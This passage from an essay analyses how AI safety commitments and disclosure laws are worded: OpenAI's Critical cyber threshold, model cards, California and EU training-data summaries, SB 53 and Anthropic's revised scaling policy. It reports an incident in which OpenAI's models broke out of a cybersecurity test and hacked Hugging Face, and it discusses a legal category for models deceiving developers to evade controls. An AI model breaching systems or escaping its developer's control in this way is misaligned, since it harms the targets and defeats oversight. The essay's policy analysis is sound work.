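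The breach also started a dispute about the Critical level, at which OpenAI has to halt development. A model can reach this level in cybersecurity in two ways:

- It finds and builds working exploits "of all severity levels" for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

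Johnston thought that a plain reading covered the breach, but conceded that the flaws might not include the most severe kind. That objection affects only the first route, because the second has no severity condition, though "novel" and "hardened" are still open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. It later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical.

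OpenAI applied the Critical level to its next major model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of the training of OpenAI's latest models and reported that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. These steps delayed the company's work and cost it money, so they are good evidence against the view that it would ignore its framework whenever compliance became expensive.

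It is harder to know how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI gave both the breach and the findings about Astra as reasons, and it had begun restricting its research systems immediately after the breach. But after the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, whereas for other advanced models it required this only in training and evaluation. The framework's threshold therefore seems to have changed what the company did, although the only account comes from OpenAI.

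OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra, and some training and evaluation continued under the new requirements. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" only until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards for the Critical level, so it could end the halt by writing the standards down. But other clauses require it to have sufficient safeguards in place during development. Whether the partial pause complied therefore depends on when OpenAI finished specifying its standards and whether the work that continued met them.

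An optional verb mattered here too. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would "expect to further update" the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was still rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI broke no promise, because "expect" only makes a prediction. But for its most dangerous models, the company had to apply rules it had considered unfinished.

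OpenAI's practice has since moved closer to what the critics wanted. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November 2026 the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This goes well beyond its monitoring in February, but it is a current practice, which OpenAI can change more easily than a written requirement.

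## Summaries written for the public: model cards and training-data disclosures

Critics could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because the company had described the limits of its monitoring in the model's system card. Such documents are often the only evidence outsiders have about how a company tests its models and what data it trains them on. But they are summaries, and the company usually chooses what to leave out.

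### What a model card was meant to contain

Model cards began as a way to show whether a model makes more mistakes about some people than about others. Developers had released face recognition and other systems with little information about how well they worked for different groups, and the people affected discovered the errors themselves. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages with each model. A card would break down test results by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. It would also describe the model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, test data, training data and known weaknesses.

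The paper includes cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that rates how toxic online comments are. Both cards cover the risk of unequal errors.

| What a reader might ask | Smile detector | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developers test? | Errors by age and gender | Accuracy on comments that mention sexual orientation, gender identity or race |
| How? | Four error rates on a public set of celebrity photographs, with margins of error | One measure of accuracy on artificial sentences built from templates |
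| Against what limit? | None | None |
| With what consequence? | None | None |

The 0.5 threshold in the smile detector's card is only the score at which the software labels a face as smiling. Neither card specifies how unequal the errors would have to be for the developer to withhold the model. Mitchell and colleagues intended a card to accompany a model that had already passed a careful review of its benefits and risks, and the card leaves out the earlier decision to release it.

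This works well enough for someone choosing a product. When the detector labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A company making a photo app for teenagers might accept that, while one making an app for care homes could look for another model. The buyer sets the limit on errors and rejects a model that exceeds it. With frontier models, however, the people a biological weapon might kill don't choose the model, so they can't supply the missing limit or consequence.

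### How little a card can contain

Mitchell and colleagues let developers adapt the sections of a model card and keep proprietary details private. They acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. They therefore also recommended other tools, such as external audits.

A law or promise that only requires a company to "publish a model card" takes over this flexibility without the other tools. Suppose the developer in the invented release example publishes this about model A, which answered 45 of the 100 questions about dangerous pathogens:

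> We tested the model for biological risks with outside experts and applied safeguards before release.

The developer could publish the same sentence about model F, which passed the test, so readers could not learn from it that the other model had failed. A sentence in a summary informs readers only if it would be false of some other model the developer might have released. This sentence rules out the possibility that the developer did no testing, but little else.

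A more informative version is still short:

> An independent laboratory gave the model ten attempts at each of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens. It answered 45, above our limit of 20, so we delayed the release until a filter reduced the score to 12.

A reader of this version knows what the laboratory tested, how, against what limit and with what consequence. It takes 38 words instead of 15, so a shortage of space does little to explain why the first version omits these details.

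### What developers fill in

Studies of model cards suggest that developers document how a model works more readily than how it might fail. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Many models had no card. Fuller cards moderately increased downloads, so developers had at least some commercial reason to write them.

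*AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), a smaller study of 100 cards from the same site, found a similar pattern. More than 90 percent of the cards included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60 percent listed unsuitable uses, and only about 20 percent discussed interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's inner workings. The high figure for evaluation metrics seems to conflict with the earlier study, but the samples differ, and a card can name a metric without explaining the test.

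Most models on Hugging Face are far less capable than frontier models, so these studies are better evidence about developers' habits than about severe risks. The largest companies could afford to document their models better.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The largest companies don't do much better, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual comparison led by Stanford researchers. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model, from its training data to its effects on society. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt for many purposes.

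The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)). The two groups may not be fully comparable, because a company that writes its own report can direct the scorers to material they might otherwise miss.

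The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gives the 2025 average as 41, four points above the 2023 figure. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition. The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid the lowest scores but have little reason to aim for the highest.

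The fall doesn't prove that companies have become 17 or 18 points more secretive, because the researchers also added four companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, and changed the criteria for the first time, making several stricter. A company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. The low average is still informative, because the stricter criteria were meant to reward disclosures that readers can use. IBM's score also shows that a commercial developer can meet nearly all the criteria, although a company with fewer valuable secrets gives up less by doing so.

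The weak areas matter most here. Companies usually publish the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but they disclose much less about these points:

- how they ran the tests
- whether outsiders took part
- whether anyone could reproduce the results
- whether the test questions had also appeared in the training data, in which case a high score may only measure memory

Of the eight parts of a norm, companies tend to publish some evidence but leave out much of the test method and any outside judge. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also reports that the 13 companies share little or nothing about their models' environmental and social effects.

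### Cards that arrive late

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. It said the March version was an experimental release. Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models, so whether the card was late depends on whether a version the public can already use counts as released. Google's similar argument about Deep Think in February 2026 depended on what counts as a new model.

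A model card is much less useful if it is published late, because people need the information when they decide whether to use the model. A drafter can prevent disputes over timing by setting a deadline, such as "on or before the day on which any member of the public can use the model". Two recent laws on training data, the material from which a model learns, set such a deadline. They differ much more in how they specify what developers must disclose.

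### California's "high-level summary"

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post "a high-level summary of the datasets used" in development. The statute doesn't define "high-level", but it lists twelve topics the summary must cover (AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35*). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points ("which may be in general ranges"), the collection period, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The section sets no penalty of its own.

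The law firm Goodwin (2026) predicted that other developers would probably follow the example of the first postings by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's was short and touched on all twelve topics, while Anthropic's was more structured. If Goodwin is right, the companies with the most to hide will largely determine what "high-level" means in practice, unless a court or the state steps in.

Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, compared Anthropic's document with the statute and found several answers that gave readers almost nothing:

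- On size, Anthropic wrote that its datasets comprised "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Johnston thinks this is far too low, since Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. Strictly speaking, 15 trillion is also billions, namely 15,000 of them.
- On aggregate consumer information, Anthropic wrote that the data "may include" it "to the extent such information is present". This is true of any dataset.
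- On the collection period for public data, Anthropic referred readers to its model cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its newest public model, did not contain the period.

The last answer is the clearest failure, because the detail was missing from both documents. Johnston's claim that an AI model wrote the text is less important and rests mainly on detection software and stylistic habits. Johnston also thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be better than any of its competitors', and criticises the law for not covering dangerous material in the data, such as information about biological weapons.

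xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law gives no guidance on "how much detail developers must provide", so developers would have to disclose too much to be safe. Craswell and Calfee's theory allows for such overcompliance when a norm is vague and the penalty serious. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all disclosed very little, which suggests they did not expect a serious penalty.

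On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-data disclosure law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints the reasoning. The judge conceded that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but found that the list of topics after it makes the term precise enough at this stage.

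The court ruled only on xAI's chances of winning, so it did not settle how much detail is enough on each topic. It also noted a "distinct possibility" that xAI could win on free speech grounds. xAI put its appeal to a higher court on 18 November 2026, and the higher court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

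According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI argued that the statute required more than the company had posted, in order to show that the law would harm it. A company that wanted only to comply with as little disclosure as possible would have had good reason to argue that its posting was enough. The judge accepted that xAI faced a credible risk of enforcement, partly because the state would not rule it out.

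### The EU's fixed template

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. This phrase is no clearer than California's, but the Act also requires developers to use an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". A sufficiently detailed summary is "generally comprehensive" without being "technically detailed", and people such as copyright holders can use it to exercise their rights.

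The template turns this into fields with fairly exact instructions, as the European Commission sets out:

- For text, the company ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.
- It names every large public dataset. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data used for one type of content, such as text.
- It lists the internet domains from which it collected the most content, up to the top 10 percent of all domains. Small companies may list fewer.
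- It names its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, and describes how they behave.

Exact instructions can still let companies disclose very little. A company would tick the same box for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens as for one trained on 100 trillion. If it used 40 public text datasets of equal size, each would make up 2.5 percent of the total, and it would not have to name any of them. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* objects to the broad ranges but argues that companies should at least have completed the template they were given.

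For a long time the largest companies did not publish summaries of their training content. The duty to do so has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. Smaller developers had published summaries, including a Swiss public project and a Polish volunteer one. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* draws the obvious conclusion that well-funded laboratories could have done so too.

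Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents they found on up to 242 points, marking each point 1, 0.5 or 0 and giving more weight to the important ones. The document for the Swiss model Apertus scored 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 percent, although it was unclear whether Microsoft meant it as the required summary. Its answer to a question about public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which could be true whatever data the company had used.

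Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields in their grades, so a low score does not by itself show a breach. A high score also does not always mean that the public learned much. Bria AI scored 87 and 95 percent, but it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its powers. By 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found 39 summaries. The group, which includes two of the earlier study's researchers, mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

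Its main criticisms concern details that the template explicitly requires. No company had listed the websites it crawled, and some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers. A website owner can't block a crawler without knowing its name. Most companies named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which dated version they had used.

The count of 20 missing summaries is less certain. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a variant of Luna, one summary might be enough, but an outsider can't tell how the two are related. The missing Sol summary is another case of null compliance, like the missing audits in New York.

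### One company, two summaries

OpenAI has written summaries under both laws, so we can compare open wording with a fixed template fairly directly. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs about OpenAI's systems in general. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU.

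| Subject | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None named | GPT-6 Astra and its later releases |
| Amount of data | "trillions of tokens" of all types together | More than 10 trillion tokens of text and 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Public datasets | None named | Common Crawl, with no version |
| Web crawler | None named | GPTBot |
| Websites crawled | None named | Types of site, with no domain names |
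| Collection period | From about 2018, still continuing | About March 2013 to May 2026 for crawled data |
| AI-generated data | Used | Made with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed models |
| Copyrighted material | Data "may be protected by copyright" | No direct answer, but a description of how website owners can opt out |

The template clearly led to more disclosure, and it also made some evasions easier to see. OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" under the heading for domain names, although the instructions require names in the form "example.com". The official form offers only "yes" and "no" for whether a company has commercial licences from copyright holders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it.

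OpenAI may have a defence for omitting the domain names. The Commission's notice twice describes this part as a summary in "summarised narrative form", which sounds more like a paragraph than a list. But the template's instructions require companies to list the top 10 percent of domain names and suggest a downloadable file, so OpenAI's reading is weak. It could still become accepted if every company omits the names and the AI Office does not object.

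The collection dates are also puzzling. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary gives 2013 as the start date for crawled data, two years before the company was founded. Both may be true if the earlier material came from somebody else's crawl, though the template has a separate section for public datasets compiled by others. Readers could not have raised the question without a field for the dates.

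California's law did better on timing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all posted something under it around the January deadline, when none of them had published an EU summary. The EU's delayed enforcement may partly explain the difference, but a few vague paragraphs are also much easier to produce than a completed form, so a deadline alone was enough to get them. The EU's more demanding template seems to have needed both a deadline and the prospect of a fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

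### The case for keeping summaries short

The companies' strongest argument for brevity is competition. xAI argues that a model is only as good as its data, that rivals could copy its choice of sources, and that consumers care more about how a model performs. The judge thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from a training-data summary, but did not decide whether the benefit justifies the burden. The judge was not persuaded that disclosure would amount to taking xAI's property, because the company described trade secrets in general without identifying its own.

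California's law has no exemption for trade secrets, as the law firm Perkins Coie pointed out before the law took effect. The vague term "high-level" may partly make up for this, since a company can protect a secret by describing its data loosely. The EU dealt with the conflict between disclosure and secrecy more openly, by requiring different amounts of detail for different sources. Companies disclose little about licensed data, because the copyright holders already know about it, and more about data collected from websites, whose owners may not know it was taken. The EU's rules take more drafting, but they don't let a company be vague about everything.

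Security is a good reason to withhold some details of dangerous tests. Published questions about pathogens could help someone plan an attack, and developers could spoil the test by training their models on the questions. But publishing the number of questions, the number of attempts, the limit and the score gives away much less. The informative version of the invented card includes all four without any of the questions.

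Readability is not a strong reason to leave out the list of most-crawled domains, because a company can publish the list as a separate file. If the company crawled a million domains, the top 10 percent would be 100,000 names. That is too many for the body of a summary, but a website owner only has to search the file for one name.

A public summary also can't give everyone what they need, however long it is. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings might find a dataset and a collection period in a California summary, as Popular AI notes, but not the drawing. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this a specification gap, a mismatch between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. As one alternative, they describe a service that answers yes or no when asked whether a particular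 document was in the training data. This would help the illustrator more than a longer summary and reveal less to xAI's rivals. The Commission recommends something similar for whole websites, but companies can ignore the recommendation.

Another option is a short public text backed by a fuller confidential one. The EU already does this to some extent, since companies meet most of their other duties under the Act through documents the public never sees. It could also work well for model cards if the company published the score, the limit and the outcome, and gave the questions and full results to a regulator. Shen and colleagues stress that outsiders can hardly verify claims about training data by examining the finished model, so somebody needs access to the underlying material.

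The fuller text protects the public only if a competent person reads it. In New York, city officials missed most of the potential violations in audits that anyone could read. The AI Office can check whether a company has completed the template properly, but under the Act it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. A company could make the arrangement easier to trust by stating in one line on the public card who has read the full report and whether they agreed with its conclusions.

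## Letting the company write the detail: state laws on frontier AI

The EU's training-data template has companies answer questions that officials wrote. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, leaves much more to the company. It lists topics and requires each large AI developer to write its own rules on them and follow those rules. The developer's legal duty is therefore as strict or as loose as the rules it writes.

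### From a list of topics to a legal duty

The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI or Google would find it much harder than a New York employer does to argue that they are out of scope, although outsiders usually can't check how much computing was used to train a model.

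Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. They include:

- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards that follow from its assessments
- the use of outside assessors
- the protection of unreleased model weights
- the risks of using its own models inside the company

A company can describe its approach to a topic without promising any particular act. Either of these invented sentences would cover the topic of outside assessors:

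> Before each release, an independent laboratory tests the model and publishes its conclusions.

> We consult outside assessors when we judge that this would add useful information.

A company that publishes the first sentence breaks the law if it then releases a model without the laboratory's test. A company that publishes the second could hardly break the law, because it can skip the consultation by judging that it would add nothing.

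The table shows which parts of the norm come from the act and which the company supplies.

| Part | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Bound party | The act | Frontier developers, with most duties on the large ones |
| Trigger | Both | 10²⁶ operations for the act as a whole; the company's own capability thresholds for each safeguard |
| Required act | The company | The safeguards it describes |
| Threshold | The company | How good those safeguards have to be |
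| Test method | The company | Its own assessments |
| Evidence | The act | A public framework, and a report with each new model |
| Judge | The act | A court, if the state attorney general sues |
| Consequence | The act | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |

These laws still improve on a voluntary promise. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, California had an official who could ask a court to decide.

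The penalty is small for companies of this size. Gallagher points out that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year when the article appeared, so $1 million was about 26 minutes of revenue. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether 100 days of breaking the same rule is one violation or 100. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, such as publishing a basic report with each model, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

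The act is fairly exact about timing. A developer must publish its report no later than when it makes a model available for others to use, so Google could not easily repeat its argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only an experimental release. The duty also covers a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but one of the ten topics is how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. A dispute like the one over Deep Think would thus depend on Google's own definition.

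Companies may also rewrite their frameworks. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nothing in the act stops the new version from being weaker. Suppose a framework forbids releasing any model that fails a certain test, and the company's next model fails it. The company could delete the rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the old text binds the company until the new one is public, but the act doesn't clearly settle whether it does.

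### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
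- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from lawful activity by the federal government or from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

These numbers specify how large the harm must be, but not how probable. If a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 1,000 people, the act doesn't specify whether that risk is "material". The definition also excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents, so ten poisonings that each kill ten people would not qualify, even though they kill 100 people in total.

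A similar gap affects the duty to report incidents. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. Most incidents on the act's list involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

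The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke out during a cybersecurity test, so this category might apply, but a company could argue in good faith that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, but a more secretive company would have had a defensible reason not to report it.

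### What lawmakers removed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 left companies less freedom. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that one required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". From 2030, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year, who would check whether they had substantially complied with their own safety documents and send the attorney general a summary. Lawmakers removed the audit first and then replaced "in specific detail" with the wording about how a developer "approaches" each topic.

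The second cut removed only a few words, but it may have deprived the state of its best argument against an empty framework. The act still penalises a company that fails to publish "a compliant document", so the attorney general could argue that a framework full of generalities doesn't really describe anything. But a company could now answer that the legislature considered requiring specific detail and decided against it.

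Lawmakers had political reasons to accept a weaker bill. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious one, SB 1047, in 2024. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as "very light-touch". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The act's preamble calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the final text does much more to make reporting mandatory than to make it standardized or objective.

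New York and Illinois have followed the same model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares emergency planning in several places, notes that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks. The version the governor announced in December 2025 gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Illinois law with the other two because all three combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's higher fine doesn't make a loose framework any stricter.

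### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company already had a detailed safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It could have used this policy as its framework under the act, but it wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

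Anthropic said it would use the new document to comply with SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sets out capability levels and the company's approach to safeguards. The older policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and reflect what the company considers best practice, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law.

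Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If Gallagher is right, California can penalise Anthropic for breaking the looser framework but not for breaking the more detailed policy, at least directly. Gallagher infers that Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

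A more charitable explanation is legal caution. A voluntary policy can include ambitious goals that the company might miss, but any competent lawyer would advise that a document with fines attached include only what the company is sure of achieving. Even so, if lawyers at every company give this advice, every legally binding framework will be thin, whatever the companies' motives.

The attorney general could try to argue that the voluntary policy is binding too. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy largely fits that definition. A footnote in the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* partly answers this argument. It says the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as existential threats, and leaves SB 53's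 definition to separate compliance documents. Anthropic could also point out that the act refers to a developer's framework in the singular. Anthropic would probably win, but a court might care more about what a document does than about its title.

The law still partly covers a voluntary policy. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic's voluntary policy described a filter that did not exist, the state could sue. But a company that sincerely makes a promise and later withdraws it has not made a false statement.

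### How version 3 dropped the pause

Anthropic withdrew such a promise on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding requirements, such as a strong argument that a model won't enable a catastrophe, are now recommendations to the industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

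The company still commits to delaying its work in some situations, which depend mostly on its competitors. "Highly capable" here means roughly "able to double the speed of AI progress."

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
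| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until it at least matches their safety |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | None |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, but Anthropic changed the policy with it in mind. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the first two situations, Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is clear or strong enough. An update in April 2026 added that the company remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. As with "may pause", Anthropic can't violate this statement, whatever it does.

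Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
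- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet some of the later requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

The company also considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but rejected this because it would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Under the constraint test, a hollow commitment to pause rules out no more than a deleted one, though readers can at least see that the deleted one is gone.

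Anthropic's first reason is also a fair warning about if-then commitments in general, which depend on someone being able to tell whether the "if" has happened. Its third reason is weaker support for what it did. If one safeguard may be impossible, that justifies changing the requirement for that safeguard, but the company removed its general commitment to pause. Gallagher thinks the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic and its critics agree more than they seem to, since both think a burdensome promise is hard to keep unless it also binds competitors.

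The old policy seems to have changed what the company did. Anthropic says the policy pushed staff to develop filters that block content about chemical and biological weapons, which the company began using in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it describes a specific safeguard with a date.

Version 3 also added duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks its models' benefits justify their dangers. About once a year, an outside firm must check whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were good. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. In terms of the eight parts, Anthropic gave up much of the required act but provided more evidence and a limited outside judge.

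Later versions improved some of the details. Version 3 defined a highly capable model as one that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it meant AI progress. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

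Anthropic had welcomed SB 53 when it published its compliance framework, for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices. The law did not protect the promise to pause, because that promise concerned the company's conduct and was part of its voluntary policy. Anthropic explained its decision publicly, but SB 53 probably did not require it to.

### Why precise promises carry more legal risk

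American law on misleading statements gives companies another reason to be vague. Courts call a statement puffery if it is too vague to count as a promise or a claim of fact, and a company usually can't be held liable for it.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), for example, shareholders sued the health insurer Cigna after federal regulators found serious problems in its Medicare business and stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. They sued over Cigna's statements that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules and expected to keep devoting significant resources to compliance. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

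Five years earlier, in *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014), the same court let shareholders proceed with a suit against a Chinese solar-panel manufacturer. Jinkosolar had described its pollution-control equipment and the teams that monitored its waste around the clock. The shareholders alleged that it had not disclosed that these measures were failing to prevent serious pollution. The court thought that such details could reassure investors that the company was taking reasonably effective steps. A lawyer who read both decisions might advise a company to mention its policies and resources but leave out the equipment and the monitoring teams.

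Both cases concern investors, and courts may treat SB 53 differently. But the act's phrase "materially false or misleading" closely resembles the language of securities law, so a judge could well apply the idea of puffery. An AI company that claims to take "robust" precautions would then be at less legal risk than one that claims its filter blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests.

SB 53 adds another disadvantage for precise promises. It excuses a false statement, such as a wrong description of the developer's testing, if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company that misses a deadline in its framework therefore can't use that defence even if the mistake was honest, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

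Anthropic's early experience shows how easily this can happen. The first version of its policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, the company reported finishing one set of tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It considered the risk minimal, which is plausible. If the deadline had been part of a legally binding framework, the delay could have been a violation. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", the same delay would not have been a violation, and the company would have had no missed deadline to report.

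Suppose a careful company makes 20 precise promises, each with a 5 percent chance of slipping in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it breaks at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

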